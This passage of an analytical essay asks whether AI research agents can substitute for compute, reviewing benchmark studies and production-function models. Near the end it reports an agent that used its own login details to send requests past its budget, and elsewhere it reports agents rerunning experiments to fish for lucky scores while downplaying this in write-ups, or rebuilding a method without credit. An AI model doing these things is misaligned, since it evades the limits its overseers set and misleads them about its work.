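Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the German. Many choices seem sensible, and testing each one uses some of the 40 hours.

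The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were judged against the best attempt.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

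compute multiplier = (compute the expert needed to reach score s) / (compute the model needed to reach score s)

Here s is the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes with a score that the model passed after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per problem and took the geometric mean, first over runs and then over problems. This direct comparison works badly for models far from the human level, so they compared older models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into human units.

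Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It probably uses compute more efficiently than the experts on these problems, but how much more is very uncertain, partly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between problems. The next highest estimate that Jaffe and Sherburn discuss for a Claude model is about 1.7, for Claude Fable 5.1, with an interval that includes 1. Both models refused to attempt one problem, so their results cover seven.

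The human baseline is stronger than one expert with 40 GPU-hours, because each expert had a separate budget and only the best attempt counted, while the models' scores are averages. A company with a fixed number of chips can't get the same benefit without also using compute on every failed attempt.

### A three-month doubling

The compute multiplier of the best available models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores, measured relative to the experts, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

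Both trends can be right, because late in a project a small improvement can take a lot of compute. Suppose the score grows with compute to the power 0.2, so doubling the compute raises it by 15%. A model that scores 15% higher at every budget then needs half the compute to reach any given score. So the three-month doubling doesn't mean that models' results get twice as good every three months. The three-month figure is also based on models spanning less than a year and on problems that can be scored quickly and cleanly.

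Models have become better at using a large compute budget. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. The experts would have needed an estimated 7% of o1's compute to match its final score.

The design leaves out much of frontier research. Researchers did not choose which problem to work on, and they ran experiments one at a time on a single chip, which is tiny by a frontier company's standards. A multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half as many chips. Extra time lets researchers learn from one result before designing the next experiment, an advantage they don't get from using extra chips to run more experiments at once.

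The mix of labour and compute was also unusual. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, nearly all for salary, because 40 hours on the chip cost only $100, whereas AI companies tend to spend more on R&D compute than on staff. TasteVal therefore shows what good judgement achieves when researchers have ample time to think about each experiment. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip.

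### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model uses compute better if it thinks for longer. They ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort, then in a version forced to keep thinking during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Efficiency rose with the amount of thinking. The forced version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. The forced version also searched the literature more widely, predicted results and wrote down when it would abandon an experiment.

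At face value, that would save about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, worth less than $30. The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%, or roughly $100, so it cost more than it saved. But if every experiment ran on a thousand chips and the percentage saving stayed the same, the thinking would save over $27,000. Extra thinking is more worthwhile when experiments are expensive, and AI companies' experiments cost much more than these.

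A researcher who could predict every result would not need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict the score. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Because training results vary by chance, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed half the gap between these two errors, so researchers still need to run experiments, but the trend suggests that future models will close 90% of it by late 2030.

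The models are better than people at some ways of saving compute, but not all. The strongest human experts measured the random variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually changed one thing at a time, but Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

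Clean scoring may also help the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to build their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop, and the experts did not try this harder version. Still, researchers at AI companies often work without a reliable score, so the main results may overstate how well the models would do there.

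### What a 1% improvement costs

METR's study of the speedrun estimated how much human labour each 1% improvement took. Two contributors recalled spending a total of 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with reported times, so METR scaled them up by a factor of 1.58. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, which METR valued at roughly $2,500.

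The contributors used little compute. One spent about $3,000 on 18 records, or roughly $170 each, and one of the two told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". That is easy to believe at this scale, where a full test takes under two minutes, but a frontier company may wait weeks for a large test.

The estimate of human effort is uncertain. The scaling factor comes from six records and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62, which would mean a 1% improvement took between about 11 and 26 hours. The estimate also omits general thinking, though one contributor reported around 500 hours of thinking and chatting about the contest over a year, compared with METR's total of 1,650 hours for everyone. It also excludes the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as borrowed ones.

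### When agents give better value than people

METR used this price to compare people with AI agents working alone. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and people would achieve more with a larger one. The definition assumes that agents find easy improvements quickly and then slow down more than people would.

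METR gave agents up to $10,000 and five days to improve on the speedrun record from March 2026, with constant access to 32 H100s. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the price METR put on human labour, $10,000 of it would have bought a 4% improvement. The expenditure horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no improvement.

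Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so an agent that used its whole budget spent at least $7,000 on experiments for an improvement worth one or two typical human contributions. A skilled contributor spent $170 on compute per record. The comparison exaggerates the difference in judgement, because METR's set-up kept many chips available at all times and the contributor had worked on earlier versions of the code, where different improvements were available. Still, a roughly fortyfold difference in spending suggests that people can save a lot of compute by thinking about what to test.

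Noise made the agents look better than they were. Training times and final scores vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best result is partly selecting for luck. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If all of them had been equally good and it had measured each once, the best would still have looked about three standard deviations better than average. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR therefore reran its solution at least 40 times. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The contest's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's real speed-up, and half of GPT-5.5's, came from changes worth adopting. Some of the other changes, such as freezing part of the model just before training ended, worked only for the contest's exact target.

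The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work, as METR's own check shows.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are four times as expensive as METR thought, Opus 4.8 is better value than people for the whole $10,000 budget. If people cost $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 is hardly worth using alone. The ranking of the two models also changes, so the horizon is better evidence that both models beat the older ones than it is of how either compares with people.

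Agents have also improved since July. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect compared agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Part of Fable 5's lead came from running for almost nine days, against three for Opus 4.8, but it was also ahead after 24 hours, with 41% against 16%. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a budget version of the speedrun. METR's horizons from July are therefore probably too low for current models.

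Some of this progress used a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, using 14,000 H200 hours. The better agent reduced training steps from 2,990 to 2,930 (2%). This improved on the human result at the time, but it is hardly an example of cognitive labour replacing compute.

People working with AI may do better than either alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The better assistant saved nearly half the time needed to produce code that uses less compute.

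### Inventing a new method

In October 2026, the same month as TasteVal, Epoch AI published a much less favourable assessment of AI agents as researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can invent a machine learning method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and told them to develop something new that scored better.

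Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

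Some models also struggled to implement a method they had probably seen or been given. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the project, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

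Epoch AI therefore answered no to its own question, although Owen and Bye expect rapid progress. The agents had not produced a useful invention, they struggled to carry out a good idea even when they had one, and people had to check all their claims. This last problem limits how much labour AI can save, because if people must review every result, using more AI researchers requires more human reviewers.

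Another test had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did the engineering but failed at the research, partly because they managed resources badly and were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working. The two agent-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World, and one reviewer called the experiments "bizarre".

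### Why the two tests disagree

A researcher can do well on TasteVal by choosing known methods, combining them sensibly and tuning the result. InnovationEval required an invention, and Epoch AI gave little credit for anything else. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final TasteVal solutions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything new by this standard either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a published component.

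The human comparisons differ even more. TasteVal gave its experts the same problems and budget as the models. InnovationEval compared agents with a paper that Epoch AI chose because its method, SDPO, worked. Most research ideas fail, and a typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Nobody gave such a team the task, so we can't infer from the 15% score how AI compares with an average human researcher, only that these agents could not reliably produce a good new method on demand.

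Compute probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the InnovationEval agents had 75 times as many GPU-hours as a TasteVal researcher. Differences between models might explain some of it, since Epoch AI did not test Opus 5.5. But later models also fell short, even when they had probably seen the answer.

The best models now probably search efficiently among known methods when someone else supplies a clear problem and a trustworthy score. This can save a lot of compute, since much of AI research is this kind of search. But efficient search would not make up for missing experiments in work that depends on new ideas or on knowing which results to trust.

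### Better labour and more labour

METR argues that even if an agent can achieve more than a person for $1,000, running it twice won't necessarily double the improvement. It compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them clean, so a second copy finds little left, but a taller picker can still reach more. In the speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvements to code that people had already optimised, while newer models did.

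Human researchers also differ greatly in how much they contribute. Ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up. Some may have put in more hours, but such uneven contributions make it risky to assume that doubling the number of contributors would double the progress.

The production function shows why the distinction matters when compute is fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn treat better taste as a multiplier on research compute. If T is this multiplier, the formula for research effort becomes

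F = (γ(TK)^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Adding researchers raises L, while having better ones raises T. The table shows the resulting effort when compute stays fixed and T rises from 1 to 2.3, the figure from TasteVal. Both inputs start at one unit and have equal weights.

| Change | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.3 times the taste | 1.4 | 1.5 |
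| Both | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited labour | 2 | 32 |
| Unlimited labour and 2.3 times the taste | 4.6 | 74 |

Extra labour moves research towards its ceiling, while better taste in choosing experiments raises that ceiling. Taste also matters more when labour is plentiful. With σ at 0.5, the same improvement in taste raises research effort by about 40% at the original level of labour, but doubles it when there is ten times as much labour. If AI makes ordinary research labour abundant, taste will matter more than it does now.

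The figure of 2.3 is only an illustration, because it comes from small problems on a single chip and might be lower or higher in frontier research. The evidence on the amount of labour is weaker still, because none of these experiments gave the same total compute to one, ten and a hundred equally good researchers. The test of longer thinking comes closest, and its result is compatible with no benefit.

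AI tends to provide better researchers and more of them at the same time. An outstanding human researcher can direct only a few projects, so less exceptional people direct most of a company's experiments. A company whose AI model has better research taste than its staff could use copies of that model to direct every experiment.

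## How much does extra compute add, and has an experiment varied both inputs?

Experiments with fixed compute show what thinking can add. To estimate σ, we also need to know what compute adds, and whether it adds more when there is more thinking. Several groups have given AI research agents bigger budgets and recorded the results, but "budget" can mean chips for experiments, tokens for the agent's own thinking, running time, or a mixture of these. To measure the return to research compute, an experimenter has to vary only the amount of compute available for experiments.

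### More time and more money

For *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan built a test from five machine learning papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code, left the older methods as baselines, and asked an agent to invent a method that beat them. The agent, based on GPT-5, had one A100 chip, 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run. It beat the strongest baseline in only one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method.

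Scores typically stopped rising after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve. The extension gave the agent more thinking and more chip time, but the agent spent much of the extra time on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones it had already run.

The agent used its resources badly. Even when told the central idea of the original paper, it failed to beat the baselines. When it could run several experiments at once, its average score fell from 39% to 13% of the original papers' results. In one of these runs, it started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. More copies of the agent might not have helped much either, because in over 20 attempts at one task it always proposed variations on the same recipe.

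GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer models gain more from long runs, as Claude Fable 5 did in the NanoGPT speedrun. The nine-hour plateau is therefore better evidence about the GPT-5 agent than about the returns to compute in general.

Some agents don't use their whole budget. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had separate limits on tokens, compute and time, and could check all three at any moment. In both runs, they spent less than half of the money they had for model usage. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left.

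*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents an adjustable budget to improve a small language model and the software that connects it to its tools. The budget, normally $500 per run, pays for training, running models and generating data, while a separate account pays for the agent's own thinking. Raising the budget therefore comes close to adding research compute alone, although agents can also spend it on answers from stronger models.

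Meng and colleagues doubled the allowance to $1,000 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks, one of real software bugs and one of command-line tasks. Scores rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. Astra gained only 7 successes in 300 attempts on one benchmark and 5 in 267 on the other. On the command-line tasks, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and its score fell from 27% to 21%. But each combination had only one run, and no run used up its allowance, so raising the limit can't show what the agents would do with more compute.

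### Better chips

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers from start to finish, then repeated part of the study with better chips. In this part, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote three papers on each of eight topics using an A6000 chip and three more on each using the much faster H100, with matched budgets. AI reviewers who could inspect the code and results gave the A6000 papers an average of 4.51 out of 10 and the H100 papers 4.26. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the agent's experimental design, not compute.

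The design is good because it adds compute without adding labour, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper lists the hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so the size of the increase is unclear. The scores are also noisy. Another AI reviewer's scores for Codex had a standard deviation of 0.85, and if the scores here varied as much, a gap of 0.25 between two sets of 24 papers is about one standard error. The better chips may still have helped slightly.

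Codex may not have tried to use the extra compute. Zhang and colleagues checked the original papers by hand and judged that 41% of Codex's had too few experiments to support their claims, for example only one small dataset or one random seed. More compute could have fixed many of these papers. But Codex planned fewer experiments than the other agents, under six per paper, and often presented its work as a pilot study.

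### Runs that used more compute

A much larger study suggests that compute does help. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, for 312 runs in total. Each run could use up to 40 experiments and 18,000 seconds of processor time. The limit did not count the model's thinking, so "budget" here means compute for experiments.

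Within each combination, runs that used more compute tended to score higher. The rank correlation between compute and score was +0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Across the six combinations, it ranged from +0.38 to +0.70.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that the correlation doesn't show cause and effect. An agent whose search is going well may keep going, so that success leads to more computing. But the runs that used little compute hadn't stopped early. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the allowance still carried out 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute. So the correlation mostly reflects the size of experiments, not their number. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the allowance, it fell to +0.12. This could mean that returns to compute diminish, but correlations also tend to shrink when all the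 runs in a group use similar amounts.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse, fixing each run at 100 experiments and letting the amount of thinking between them vary without limit. They ran six research agents, all using GPT-5.4, three times on each of 18 machine learning tasks. Across the 324 runs, neither total tokens nor running time was significantly associated with the final result. An agent that kept any change that helped did almost as well as the best agent, which used an elaborate tree search.

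Extra thinking may still help despite this result. The agents used different numbers of tokens because their designs differed, and a wasteful design can use many tokens without thinking any better. A proper test would give the same agent different amounts of thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn did this, but only with compute fixed at 40 GPU-hours.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also measured how much extra attempts added, with each attempt adding both an agent and its compute. Their score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. It started at 0.715, and a typical attempt that followed the rules raised it by 0.026. Keeping the best of three attempts raised it by 0.035, and the best of ten by 0.040. Ten times as much of both inputs therefore produced about 1.5 times the gain. If the gain measured progress exactly, λ, the parameter for duplicated effort, would be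 only about 0.2. The true value could be higher, because each further improvement in such a score tends to be harder than the last. Separate attempts also can't build on each other's results, whereas researchers in the same company can.

### Eight workers with eight GPUs

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, comes closest to varying both inputs. It describes a system that competes in 30 past contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. A central program keeps a collection of candidate solutions and sends them to AI workers. Each worker improves one solution or combines two, tests the result on a GPU and returns it for other workers to build on. The system ran with one, two, four or eight workers for up to 72 hours.

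The score is a percentile rank, where 100 means beating every human entrant. The table shows average scores for six of the set-ups, with standard errors between 3 and 4 points.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four workers, four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers that don't share results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
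| Eight workers that act in a single step | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Eight workers with a newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

After 72 hours, eight workers that shared results were 12.5 points ahead of a single worker, while eight that worked separately were only 1.7 points ahead. The amount of duplicated effort depends heavily on how a group organises its work, so λ isn't a fixed feature of AI research.

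Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores for different numbers of workers, N, and running times in hours, t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = a × log(b_t × t + 1) × log(b_N × N + 1)

P is the predicted percentile rank. The fitted constants are a = 0.973, b_t = 2.631 and b_N = 4.854, and the logarithms must be base 10 to match the reported scores. For one worker and 24 hours, g is 1.35 and P is 57, compared with an actual score of 56.8. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

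It also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C, between more workers and more time. The formula treats b_t × t and b_N × N in exactly the same way, so for a given C their contribution is largest when they are equal. Since t = C/N, the best number of workers is

N* = √(b_t × C / b_N)

rounded to a whole number. With 96 GPU-hours, the best choice is seven workers for about 14 hours. With four times as many GPU-hours, it is 14 workers for about 27 hours. The best number of workers therefore grows with the square root of the budget.

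The square root comes from the shape of the formula, so fitting it to other data would change only the constant in front. That constant depends on the AI model. For a newer version of Google's Gemini, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept b_N the same and found a b_t of 0.481, which reduces the best number of workers for 96 GPU-hours from seven to three. The formula also fits less well for larger numbers of workers. It predicts that going from four workers to eight would add about 4 points after 24 hours, but the actual gain was 0.6. After 72 hours, four workers did slightly better than eight.

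The study can't provide an estimate of σ because every worker has its own GPU. Adding a worker adds labour and compute in the same proportion, and running the system for longer also adds both. In the CES formula, multiplying both inputs by eight multiplies effort by eight whatever the value of σ. Runs with a constant ratio of labour to compute would therefore look the same whether the inputs were perfect substitutes or useless without each other.

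Two of the comparisons change the thinking while keeping the number of GPUs at eight. The system reached a score of 71.7 in three hours with the newer Gemini model and in 24 hours with the older one. Better thinking therefore replaced seven eighths of the GPU-hours needed for that score, although both models may have seen winning solutions to these contests in training.

The other comparison is between workers that could reason, run code and fix errors over many steps and workers that had to act in a single step. Taking many steps added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72 hours. Because gains are harder near the top, we can also convert the scores to odds, P/(100 − P). The advantage still shrinks, with the multi-step workers' odds 25% higher after three hours and 13% higher after 72. We would expect this if thinking can replace experiments, because thinking would then matter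 most when compute is scarce. But the differences are small enough to be noise, and a longer run includes more thinking as well as more compute.

### The two missing combinations

An experimenter could separate the effects of the two inputs by running the same system in two more set-ups: eight workers sharing one GPU, and one worker with eight GPUs. With the set-ups of one worker on one GPU and eight workers on eight GPUs, these would cover every combination of low and high labour and compute. Random assignment matters because companies tend to give more compute to their best researchers and most promising projects, which makes compute look more productive than it is.

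The table gives the CES formula's predictions when the inputs have equal weights and the high level is twice the low level. Each figure is a multiple of the effort when both inputs are low.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double labour only | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Double compute only | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Product of the two separate results | 1.78 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Double both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

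If doubling both inputs achieves more than the product of the separate results, σ is below 1. If it achieves less, σ is above 1. To see why, take the logarithm of effort and ask how extra compute changes the proportional gain from extra labour:

∂² ln F / ∂K∂L = (F_K F_L / F²) × (1/σ − 1)

The first part is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether σ is above or below 1, whatever the weights on labour and compute. The rule also holds for any amount of duplicated effort, because the pace of progress is proportional to F^λ, which multiplies the whole expression by λ.

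Comparing the joint gain with the *sum* of the separate gains would be a mistake, because that tests only for complements in the everyday sense. With σ at 2, the inputs are gross substitutes, yet doubling both adds 1, while doubling each separately adds 0.46, or 0.91 when the two gains are summed before rounding.

Scoring results by percentile rank would understate the gain from increasing both inputs, because a rank can't go above 100, and would make complements look like substitutes. A better measure would be how many times researchers halved the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

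Another solution is to try more than two levels of each input and find combinations that reach the same score. Suppose a team loses half its labour. With equal weights on the two inputs, it would need 1.67 times as much compute to make up for the loss if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and 2.24 times as much if σ is 0.83. If σ is 0.5, no amount of compute would be enough. This method works with any score that rises as research improves, because the experimenter only needs to recognise equal results.

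A limited search found no experiment on people or AI agents that randomly varied both compute and cognitive labour. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted AI companies to produce. They called the existing estimates of σ from company spending inconclusive.

### What a trial would cost

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the spending study, proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve AI software. This would remove the main weakness of the flight-delay study, where the agents decided how much compute to use. But changing compute alone gives the return to compute, and a single return is consistent with many values of σ. For example, doubling compute multiplies effort by 1.33 whether σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, or σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.415.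 To distinguish these cases, the trial would need to test a wide range of compute budgets or vary the amount of labour too. Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to estimate σ.

The obvious objection to such an experiment is its cost, which depends mostly on how much the experimenter changes the inputs. In the flight-delay study, the standard deviation between identical runs was about 40% of the average gain. If research results generally vary that much, a standard calculation gives the number of runs each of the four combinations needs for the experiment to have an 80% chance of distinguishing σ from 1.

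| True σ | Doubling the inputs | Multiplying the inputs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 8,900 | 75 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 13 |

An experiment that varied both inputs would be practical if it changed them tenfold, but not if it only doubled them. The design with five runs per combination would cost around $1 million with human experts and $31,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, based on the average cost of an attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste. If σ is 0.83, those figures rise to about $15 million and $470,000.

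Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. It would let an experimenter give a thousand copies of a model one GPU to share for their experiments. Automation could push companies towards such high ratios of labour to compute, where σ may differ from its value in today's research teams. The drawback is that the trial would measure how well AI labour replaces compute, and current agents often leave compute unused. A model that runs too few experiments at any budget would make compute look unimportant.

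AI agents may also get around their budget limits. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and used them to send other models 15 requests that weren't charged to its budget. A monitoring system detected this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results. The requests were worth only about six cents, but a trial that compares budgets depends on agents staying within them.

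The cheapest option on Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, which are the three comparisons the two-by-two test requires. The earlier guesses about Anthropic, 1.5 for twice the researchers and 1.18 for twice the GPUs, cover the first two. Their product is 1.77, so an answer above that to the third question would have implied a σ below 1. But managers would have to guess very accurately, since the product of the separate results in the table above only rises from 1.78 to 2 as σ goes from 0.5 to 1. It would be better to ask about tenfold increases. With equal weights and no duplicated effort, the joint result would then be 10, while the product of the separate results would be about 3 if σ is 0.5 and 19 if σ is 2.

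One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader preferred to study the real tasks that AI would have to automate and the obstacles to automating them. Such a study would help predict when AI could supply the labour, but it wouldn't show how much that labour could achieve without more chips.

Scale is a harder problem than cost. The prices above are for experiments on a single chip. With a thousand chips in place of each one, compute would add about $11 million to the cost of even the smallest design. Yet a thousand chips for 40 hours is only about a seventh of the compute Hugging Face used for the final run of its 3-billion-parameter model. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing whether new methods work at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

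## Do results from small experiments hold at frontier scale?

Few companies can test an idea at frontier scale, and even they can't do it often, so researchers try most ideas on small models and infer what would happen with a large one. Using a thousandth of the frontier's compute per test lets them try a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips, but this only helps if the results reliably hold at frontier scale. If they don't, researchers have to wait for large experiments, however much thinking they do.

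### The extrapolation factor

The factor x in Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of near-frontier experiments measures how much researchers gain from small tests:

E = x × K_research / K_training

Companies usually test in stages. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, then tests the best 50 at a fiftieth. Each round uses as much compute as one frontier run, so the company has judged 1,000 ideas with the compute of two frontier runs, or 500 per run, and x is 500. If the first round wrongly rejects half of the good ideas, x is effectively 250.

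A fixed x doesn't change σ, because it multiplies the number of experiments by the same amount however much labour there is. If σ is below 1, there is still a limit to what extra labour can add.

The ceiling disappears if x keeps rising as labour grows, for example because more researchers study how results change with scale. Suppose x is proportional to L^η. The table shows research effort, which starts at 1, with fixed compute, equal weights and σ at 0.5.

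| Labour multiplied by | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 2,000 |

With η at 0.2, ten times the labour lets researchers learn as much from experiments that are 37% smaller. That modest improvement is enough to remove the ceiling, even though labour and near-frontier experiments are still strong complements. Labour replaces compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. But x can't rise forever if some effects don't appear in small models.

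### Gains that grow with scale

The usual measure of an improvement in training is its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute. An advance is *scale-independent* if its gain is about the same at every scale, and *scale-dependent* if the gain grows with compute.

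A model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, tends to fall as a power of training compute, C. If the error is aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one, then

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

When the two exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on C. When β is larger, the gain grows with C. For example, if α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A method with a gain of 0.5 at 10^18 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) would then have a gain of 5 at 10^21 and 50 at 10^24. A researcher who tested it only at the smallest scale would conclude that it doubled the compute needed for training, and drop it.

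Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by training small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size; rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between words; and FlashAttention, which does the same calculation as standard attention while moving less data around the chip. They also tested two ways to reduce the resources attention uses: multi-query attention, in which all heads share the same stored keys and values, and sparse attention, in which the model looks at only some of the earlier text.

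| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

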